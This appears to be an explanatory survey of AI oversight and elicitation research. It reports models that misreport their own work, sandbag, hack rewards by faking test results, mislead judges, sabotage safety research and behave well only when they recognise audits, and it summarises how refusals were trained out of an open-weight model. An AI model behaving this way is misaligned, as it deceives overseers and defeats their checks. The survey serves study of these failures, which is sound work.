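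Next they trained the generator, the model that writes the proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. The researchers therefore made it submit an assessment with every proof, in a fixed format, and set its reward as follows:

reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × A × M

P is the verifier's score for the proof. A is 1 minus the distance between the generator's own score and the verifier's. M is the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. If M is 1, the rewards work out like this:

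| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that cannot solve a problem gets the most reward by admitting it. This rewards a kind of honesty and also makes the model more capable, because a model that recognises its mistakes can fix them before submitting the proof. But the reward is only for agreeing with the verifier about a proof, and Shao and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

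As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find. The team noticed that confirming a fault is easier than finding one. For each new proof, they ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier vote on every criticism. If the votes confirmed enough of the harshest criticisms, the proof got the score attached to them. If the votes confirmed no criticism, the proof got a score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.

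In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure.

For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best ones to fix the faults it had found. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. By February 2026, OpenAI was publishing a model's attempts at research-level problems, and AI has since solved some famous open problems.

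The written grading rules and the mathematicians' scores for proofs and criticisms define what DeepSeek's system is trained to do. A team that wanted a model to find security holes in other people's software could write different rules and hire different experts. Much of the rest of the system would still work, because a security hole is easier to confirm than to find, just as a proof is easier to check than to write.

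The method would transfer less well to a goal such as ensuring that a model has no hidden aims. A verifier can point to the line where a proof fails, but a model's aims may not show in any line of its output. This kind of oversight works best when people can confirm a fault once someone points it out, and they can't do that for some of the faults that most worry safety researchers.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

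Even a proof that passes 64 checks may be wrong, depending on how the checks fail. Suppose 20% of a model's proofs are right, and a single check passes 95% of right proofs and 40% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 proofs, 190 of the 200 right ones and 320 of the 800 wrong ones would pass, so only 190 of the 510 accepted proofs, or 37%, would be right.

Now suppose a proof must pass four independent checks. A correct proof passes all four with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, and a wrong one with probability 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. Roughly 163 correct proofs and 20 wrong ones pass, so 89% of accepted proofs are correct.

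Independent checks are ones where missing a fault once makes it no likelier that the verifier will miss it again. Running the same model several times does not guarantee this. Suppose that one wrong proof in ten has a fault that the verifier can never see, and that each of the others passes a check one time in three. A single check still passes 40% of wrong proofs, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, so the verifier's error rates look the same as before. The results of repeated checks are very different:

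| Checks a proof must pass | Right proofs that get through | Accepted proofs that are right, if errors are independent | Accepted proofs that are right, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% | 53% |
| 4 | 81% | 89% | 65% |
| 8 | 66% | 99.6% | 62% |

With the blind spot, eight checks do slightly worse than four, because each extra check rejects a few more correct proofs but still passes all the wrong ones that the verifier can't detect.

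Training can make this worse, because a generator rewarded by the verifier will produce more of the errors the verifier misses. In the debate experiments, a solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge, even though the judge voted eight times on every solution.

The error rates in the example are realistic for difficult proofs. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 proofs of university-level problems. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, accepted 91.5% of the valid proofs and 44.8% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% and 62.1%. GPT-5.5 was stricter, accepting 78.9% and 26.7%. Kong and colleagues had picked proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed, so models probably do better on ordinary proofs.

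Some correct rejections were partly luck. When Kong and colleagues also required the model's reasons to match the experts', success at rejecting invalid proofs fell by another 12 points on average. For their own grading, they trained a verifier and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks. This combination agreed with experts much better than GPT-5.5 did, so repeated checks can be useful even when they are not fully independent.

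Developers can also use checks that fail in different ways. They could combine verifiers with different training, or have a model translate its proof into a formal language such as Lean, in which a program checks every step. Formal checking removes most of the doubt about a proof, but it has no equivalent for a medical opinion or a business plan.

### Whether companies already use these methods

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* stated in October 2026 that no leading AI company is documented as using scalable oversight protocols in production. DeepSeek's work looks like a counterexample, but whether it is one depends on what counts as a protocol. DeepSeek's system qualifies under Amodei and colleagues' definition, which covers any way of making limited human oversight go further, because mathematicians scored proofs and criticisms in the early rounds and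 training then continued without them. The system also resembles recursive reward modelling, because it uses one model to help supervise another.

DeepSeek's proof generator is a borderline case for scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues define as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The generator scored higher on the Putnam than every human contestant, but mathematicians could still grade its proofs.

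The condition "in production" is harder to meet. Shao and colleagues describe DeepSeekMath-V2 as a step in mathematical reasoning research. Google DeepMind's debate training was an experiment. Anthropic's weak-to-strong trial used production infrastructure but found no clear gain. The statement therefore seems right about debate and the other named protocols.

Companies may use AI judges in training even if no scalable oversight protocol has been documented. Elasky and colleagues note that developers already rely heavily on human experts, AI ratings or both when they train models on tasks that can't be checked automatically. An AI verifier can make a model more capable whether or not anyone calls it scalable oversight, so the lack of a documented protocol should do little to reassure someone worried about faster progress. It is also weak evidence that nobody uses these protocols, because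 companies have commercial reasons to keep their training methods private.

### The missing base case

A developer who uses one AI system to check another needs a reason to trust the first. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and compares it to a proof by induction. Such a proof shows that a statement is true of 1, the base case, and that if it is true of any whole number it is also true of the next, so it is true of every whole number from 1 up. AI-assisted oversight offers a version of the second step, since a safe assistant helps people make its successor safe. According to the post, though, nobody has yet built the first safe assistant, which would be the base case.

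In mathematics, people can make the initial judgments that AI-assisted oversight builds on. DeepSeek's mathematicians, for example, could tell a good proof from a bad one before any verifier existed. It is much harder to judge whether an assistant is hiding something, because a careful deceiver may give the same answers as an honest assistant.

The step from one system to the next is uncertain too. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) on four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Small risks also compound over generations. If each generation had an independent 95% chance of passing its safety on to the next, safety would survive ten steps only about 60% of the time.

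The post's suggestion to require approval from both unaided and AI-assisted judges would avoid depending on the assistant alone, but it works only for systems that people can judge without help.

Debate offers a better reply because it does not require a safe assistant. The judge does not have to trust either side, as long as misleading arguments lose. Kenton and colleagues tested this by telling the solver to give wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak.

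In a version with a weaker judge, the critic was told to mislead as well. The solver's accuracy again rose to roughly the normal level, but throughout training the critic kept reporting arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge accepted these reports.

Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test. Training could override the instruction because following it reduced the solver's reward. A model with a harmful learned goal might earn reward by arguing honestly throughout training and behave differently later, and researchers could not detect this from its accuracy in mathematics.

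Debate also needs a base case, which is a judge whose mistakes a skilled debater cannot exploit. This is a weaker requirement than a safe assistant, but in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, even a judge of mathematics came close to meeting it only when the critic had a word limit.

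## How elicitation brings out abilities, and who can use it

Critics, debaters and verifiers give a developer better verdicts on a model's work. Elicitation can work with very few verdicts because it draws on abilities the model learned in pretraining. This makes it cheap and means that a safety tester and a criminal can often use the same method.

### Having an ability and showing it

Models often perform worse than they could. One early experiment found that some language models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does a task well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is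 reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. Anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works won't see the ability.

Under this definition, testers can prove that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, because a better prompt may always exist. The definition also excludes abilities that need further training to bring out, which matters a great deal to people who can train the model.

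Further training can bring out an old ability or teach a new one, and accuracy before and after doesn't reveal which has happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much the model had to learn on the way. Just before the model trains on an example for the first time, they record its surprise at the right answer, which is −log₂ p bits if the model gave that answer probability p. Then

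excess description length = total surprise over n training examples − n × average surprise of the finished model on new examples

Suppose a model starts by guessing at yes-or-no questions, which gives a surprise of 1 bit per question, and ends up giving the right answer a probability of 90%, which gives a surprise of 0.15 bits. If a single example produces the whole change, only the first question has surprise above the final level, and the total excess is 0.85 bits. If the surprise falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total excess is about 424 bits. The first case looks like elicitation and the second like teaching, although the model's accuracy at the start and the end is the same in both.

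In experiments on several model families, *Bits That Count* found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching, in many cases a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full training.

Elicitation can only bring out abilities a model already has. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 examples of another model's reasoning were enough to bring out much better reasoning in a model with 32 billion parameters. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse.

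Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while an ability the model must be taught has a higher and more predictable barrier. A dangerous skill that one example can unlock is therefore much closer to public use than one would expect from its score on an ordinary test.

### Four methods and the access they need

The simplest method is to prompt the model, for example by asking it to think step by step. A developer can also train the model on demonstrations of good answers, or reward it for answers that turn out well. A fourth method uses no labels and trains the model on its own judgements after making them consistent with one another.

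| Method | What sets the target | What a person needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording of the request | Ordinary access to the model |
| Demonstrations | The example answers | The ability to train the model, and a few good answers |
| Reward | The score | The ability to train the model, a way to score answers, and a model that sometimes succeeds |
| No labels | The description of the task, as the model interprets it | The ability to train the model, its probabilities for each label, and a set of unlabelled examples |

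A company can decide who may train its model only while it keeps the model's weights (its parameters) on its own servers. If it publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can use all four methods.

### The password experiments

Natural examples of hidden abilities are hard to study because researchers rarely know what a model is failing to show. Greenblatt and colleagues created artificial examples by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the lost performance without the password, and could compare the results with the model's score when the password was present.

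For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Going from 4 demonstrations to 512 made little difference. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers need fewer because a whole program gives the model much more information about what the trainer wants than a single letter does, and is harder to memorise.

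Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and demonstrations of mathematics could unlock programming, even when the researchers had used a different password for each. But demonstrations from a subject they had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often well short of its own hidden ability, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's safety test of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

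The researchers also tried rewards without any demonstrations. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and criticising code. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem, so there were few good answers to reward.

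These locks were probably easier to undo than natural ones would be, because the researchers had trained the strong behaviour into each model shortly before hiding it. In small models that they locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though still only a small number.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A company might want its model to look less dangerous than it is, much as Volkswagen once hid its cars' emissions during tests. A model with a goal of its own might also do badly on purpose to avoid restrictions. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

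Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute with two outside partners. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless a password was present. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers.

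In the first round the blue team had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to copy the answers of a real weaker model, mistakes included, so their transcripts looked like ordinary incompetence.

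In the second round the blue team could also train the models. Training on one correct demonstration from the test restored every sandbagger's full performance. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because this training sometimes improved the honest models too, perhaps by teaching them the test's format. An improvement after training therefore does not prove that a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and for now they advise developers to remove it by training on examples from the test.

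This advice requires the tester to have a correct answer to the kind of problem she is worried about, because a demonstration from a different test did not work. She won't have one if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of any person. The sandbaggers were also password-locked models, and a model that underperforms to protect a goal might be harder to unlock, or might resist. The contest did not test such models, and with only one blue team, it can't give reliable detection rates.

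Testers without a demonstration still have some options. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a locked model's ordinary internal activity with its activity when the tester writes the first words of its reply. Writing those words partly recovers the hidden ability without any training, and the comparison helps locate the components that might be suppressing the rest.

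### Internal Coherence Maximization

The most ambitious kind of elicitation tries to do without correct answers altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It starts with a pile of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and looks for the set of true and false labels that fit together best in the eyes of the pretrained model. Each set of labels D gets a score:

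U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each claim, the researchers show the model the other claims with their labels and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to that claim's label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as "true". The weight α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

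Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The probabilities below are invented to show how the score behaves.

| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the others | α·P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
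|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first set applies one idea of harmlessness throughout and easily beats the second, which approves of honesty and of cheating. But the third set wins, because labels that are all the same are very easy to predict. (It contains two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each of them twice.) For this reason, the search doesn't rely on the score alone to get rid of contradictions. It goes like this:

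1. Pick a few claims, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Choose another claim, or return to one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling the two and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if it raises U(D). If it lowers U(D), keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.
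5. Repeat from step 2, and finally train the model on the finished labels.

The fourth step lets the search escape bad early guesses. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps.

On primary-school mathematics and on questions that invite common misconceptions, models trained on ICM's labels came within about a point of models trained on the correct ones. Wen and colleagues then tested a task that models do better than people. The model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which was the man's. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached 80%, the same as training on the true answers. The researchers chose this task to see whether the ability was already there, not to improve it. But guessing personal details from someone's writing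 is useful for surveillance, and ICM brought out this ability as readily as arithmetic.

They also used ICM to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models. ICM labelled which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the assistant. A second assistant learned from the human labels that Anthropic used for its products. Another Anthropic reward model gave the two assistants about equal scores on average. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, possibly because the human labels were especially good for subjects with definite answers. Here, an elicitation method did more for safety scores than for technical skill, at least as measured by another model.

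In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had trouble repeating some of these results when they ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. On judging which answer people would prefer, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65%. A simpler method, feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples while ruling out contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap between an untrained model with no examples and the same model with many correctly labelled ones. Even examples with random labels closed at least half the gap, apparently because they showed the model what kind of task it was doing.

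So models do seem able to supply many of their own labels, even if ICM is not the best way to get them. But there is a limit to how much those labels help. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, scores rose by around 10 points with correct labels and by much less with the models' own. A large set of correct labels probably teaches the model something that elicitation cannot bring out.

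### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always labeled that poem as better. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because a model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

Demonstrations or a reward could easily have taught this preference, because each label would have given some information about it. ICM can use only the wording of the task and the concepts already salient in the model. It therefore works much better for familiar targets than for arbitrary ones, and so isn't strictly goal-agnostic.

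This would be good for safety if most of the familiar targets were good ones. Some evidence suggests that ordinary morality is among them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used ICM to label moral judgements. One small model's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on everyday right and wrong, but only from 49% to 60% on questions comparing how much pleasure two outcomes would bring.

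But pretraining text is also full of flattery, propaganda and fraud, so those concepts are presumably just as natural to a model as kindness. Someone who used ICM to judge which of two messages was more manipulative would probably get good labels. A developer could also take the moral labels and reverse the reward, as OpenAI once did by accident. The poem test rules out targets that the user can't describe in words the model understands, but most bad aims can be described that way.

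The limit may be a bigger problem for safety than for misuse. Someone who wants propaganda can read the output and judge whether it works, but a developer who wants true answers to questions nobody can check can't tell whether the model has learned a similar concept instead of truth.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that this happens easily. When they asked models to sort politicians' and pundits' statements into true and false, nearly every method they tried sorted them by political leaning instead. In mathematics, adding a note that some character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. They didn't test ICM itself, but they tested a similar method that needs less compute. In real use there would be no correct labels to compare with, so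 such failures could go unnoticed until they did harm.

### Measuring an ability without releasing it

The safety argument for elicitation is that a company can't judge the risk of releasing a model without knowing what the model can do. A test that relies on simple prompts will miss abilities that a determined user could find within days. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must test their models with state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do.

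OpenAI did something like this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. The model refused dangerous requests, but anyone who downloaded it could try to train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They rewarded a copy of the model for complying, which brought its refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

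On most of the tests, the resulting model was weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was at best slightly ahead of other published models. These findings contributed to the decision to release. The improvement in biology came partly from the model no longer refusing and partly from new skill, so the test covered teaching as well as elicitation.

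The usual objection is that others can do whatever the testers did. Wallace and colleagues responded by keeping the retrained copies private and describing their methods only in outline. For the weights, this separates measuring an ability from deploying it, because a company can retrain a copy, test it and delete it without changing the model it sells.

The knowledge is harder to contain. Training on a few good answers is a standard technique, so secrecy about one experiment would not keep it from people who have the weights. Commercial incentives also make it hard to reserve the gains for testers, because a company that finds a cheap way to raise its model's score has good reason to put the improvement into the product. Following the advice to train sandbagging away has the same effect if the company does it to the model it sells, since both customers and testers then get the recovered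 ability.

How well the separation holds therefore depends mainly on who can train the model after the test. If the company keeps the weights and controls further training, outsiders can use little besides prompts, and testers can go well beyond what most misusers could manage. If the company publishes the weights, testers have to anticipate every method anyone may devise later, because nobody can recall the copies. A tester who finds that one demonstration unlocks a dangerous ability also learns how little an attacker would need, and the company can respond by not publishing the weights.

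## What training does and does not settle about a model's goal

Elicitation can reveal what a model is able to do. A developer also needs to know what the model will pursue when nobody is scoring it. A high score in training is poor evidence of that, because models with quite different goals can often earn the same score.

### Different goals, same reward

In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which it earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. An agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted to go right would have scored the same in every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal.

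Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilful agent with the wrong goal can bring about outcomes as bad as its skills allow, rather than just the accidents a clumsy agent causes.

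In another of their games, the agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, and when the researchers reversed the ratio, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

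Researchers trained an agent in a maze by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. It isn't clear that this was a mistake, because colour and shape had always gone together in training and the researchers had never needed to decide which one they cared about.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both across everything training covers.

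More varied training can help where a more accurate score cannot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on its location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

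If situations that expose a wrong goal are too rare, training does little to correct the agent. For example, if the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs right still averages at least 9.99 points out of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes concentrating training on the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The agent can fall short by all 10 points when the coin is out of place, so this method would give that level much more weight. The paper proves that an ideal version of the method would be robust to such errors. Agents trained with current versions made fewer of these errors than agents trained in the ordinary way, but still made some.

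These remedies work only if training includes cases in which the right goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour. Somebody has to think of the wrong goal beforehand, or build an environment varied enough to expose it by chance. Predicting a model's goal from its training alone is still a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Developers nearly always train language models in several stages, and the paper notes that researchers know little about the combined effect of multiple stages.

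### A language model that learned to choose A

The same thing can happen to a language model. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at A. The models earned reward for choosing the right letter and for using the required format. Every answer rewarded as correct was correct, but a model could do equally well by solving the problem or by choosing A.

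They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. The reward was identical, so the difference must have come from the models themselves, but the researchers found that size alone did not explain it.

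Many of the affected models still worked out the correct number but then chose A anyway. An AI judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of the answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. A stricter check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, found it in 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but both figures were far higher than those for the same model trained on shuffled answers.

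The preference for A also spread to other subjects, such as biology and management. On a small set of these questions, one 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled answers. Mishra and colleagues also gave it a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. Someone who had tested only the version with the harmful act as option A might have concluded that the training had given the model bad values.

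Another 200 steps of training with shuffled answers repaired some models fully and others only partly. Two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter models still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

A preference for choosing the letter A on multiple-choice questions is a very simple goal. A developer who suspected it could confirm it in minutes by shuffling the answers, but it is much harder to test for a goal that nobody has thought of.

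### How much good behaviour should count

A simple calculation shows why some good behaviour is strong evidence about a model's goal and some is no evidence at all. Suppose a developer thinks that her model either has the goal she intended or is seeking a high score by any means, and she puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of the intended goal. That is a probability of 80%. The rule for updating the odds is

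new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the model has the intended goal) / (chance of the evidence if it is seeking score)

She first watches ten thousand training episodes in which both kinds of model would act alike. The behavior she sees in each episode is equally likely from either kind, so each episode multiplies the odds by 1. After ten thousand episodes, the odds are still 4 to 1.

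She then audits twenty episodes in which the two goals conflict. In each, the model could cheat, for example by faking a test result, and has no reason to think anyone would notice. Assume that a model with the intended goal never cheats and that a score-seeker cheats in 10% of such episodes. The chance that a score-seeker cheats in none of the twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If she finds no cheating, the odds that the model has the intended goal rise from 4 to 1 to 4 / 0.12, or about 33 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

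This improvement disappears if a score-seeker can tell when she is auditing it. It would then behave perfectly in every audit, and twenty clean audits would leave the odds at 4 to 1. Even the suspicion that it can tell limits what she can learn:

| What she observes | Chance of this if the model is seeking score | New odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes in which both goals act alike | 1 | 4 to 1 |
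| 20 clean audits that a score-seeker can't recognise | 0.12 | 33 to 1 |
| 20 clean audits, with a 50% chance that a score-seeker recognises them all | 0.56 | 7 to 1 |
| 1,000 clean audits, with the same 50% chance | 0.50 | 8 to 1 |
| 20 clean audits that a score-seeker always recognises | 1 | 4 to 1 |

With a 50% chance of recognition, no number of clean audits can raise the odds above 8 to 1. Repeated checks of a mathematical proof had a similar limit when the verifier had a blind spot. To raise the odds further, she would need audits that look more like ordinary use, or some other kind of evidence.

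The calculation is simplified, because a model with the intended goal also makes mistakes and there are more than two goals a model could have. But it still shows that a verifier provides evidence about a model's goal only on episodes where the possible goals conflict. A verifier that grades ordinary training episodes more accurately will raise the scores of both kinds of model. If the verifier is itself an AI system, the developer also needs a reason to trust it.

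### When reward hacking spreads

The strongest evidence that rewards affect more than competence is that a flawed reward can change how a model behaves far outside the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks with tests that the models could exploit. The models learned to exploit the tests and then also misbehaved in other settings, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

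Jose and Stastny built an open version of the experiment with the open model Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems. They made the test cases wrong so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions described two ways to cheat: ending the program before any test had run, or writing the expected answers into the code. For comparison, they trained models on a patched version of the environment in which neither trick worked. They ran each condition five times. By the end of training, models that had learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time.

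They then measured misconduct in unrelated situations, such as deceiving a user or helping with a harmful request. Each model's score was the average of ten measures graded by AI judges, and a higher score meant worse conduct. The five models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models from the patched environment scored lower on average. Misconduct did not rise in runs where the model never discovered how to cheat, which suggests that the cheating caused the rise, rather than the extra training.

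The effect on ordinary Llama was modest. One of the ten measures, a scenario about a system for monitoring the AI, gave erratic results. Without it, the average score rose from 0.265 before training to 0.298 after the model learned to cheat.

The gap was larger in a second series of experiments, with four runs per condition. Before the coding problems, Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. Again leaving out the erratic measure, these models scored 0.298 before the coding problems, 0.334 after training on the patched version and 0.432 after training on the exploitable one. Closing the loopholes therefore lowered the score by about 0.1, although it measured conduct unrelated to the coding problems.

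The documents were supposed to prevent the misconduct from spreading. They did change what the model said, as it defended reward hacking in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably than ordinary Llama did. But across all ten measures, the models that were given the documents and learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and even the best of them did worse than every model that learned to cheat without the documents. A developer who relied on the model's stated opinions would have expected the models given the documents to do better.

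Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already taught the model to associate cheating with bad character, and that the documents strengthened this association instead of breaking it. They found that documents could create a new association. A model trained on documents saying that AI systems that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences began to reason about ethics that way after it learned to cheat. This matters for alignment pretraining, which also uses documents to shape a model's later conduct. Their results come from one model and one set of problems, though, and a larger or better-designed collection of documents might break the original association.

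### Inoculation prompting

If learning to cheat makes a model misbehave in other ways because of what cheating implies about its character, a developer might prevent this by changing what cheating implies. In inoculation prompting, the developer does this by telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable or even wanted. Similarly, a locksmith who opens a door at the owner's request uses a burglar's skills, but nobody would expect him to commit crimes as a result.

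Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Inoculation Prompting* with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model would ordinarily pick up both habits. But when they began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed it after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

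The proposed explanation is that training changes a model most when the model predicts the examples poorly. A model that has just been told to speak Spanish already expects Spanish answers, so training on them does little to change its general habits. Consistent with this, a very similar instruction that did not mention the behaviour in question had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They trained models on examples of insecure code, reward hacking or eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each kind of training made the model misbehave beyond what the examples showed. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

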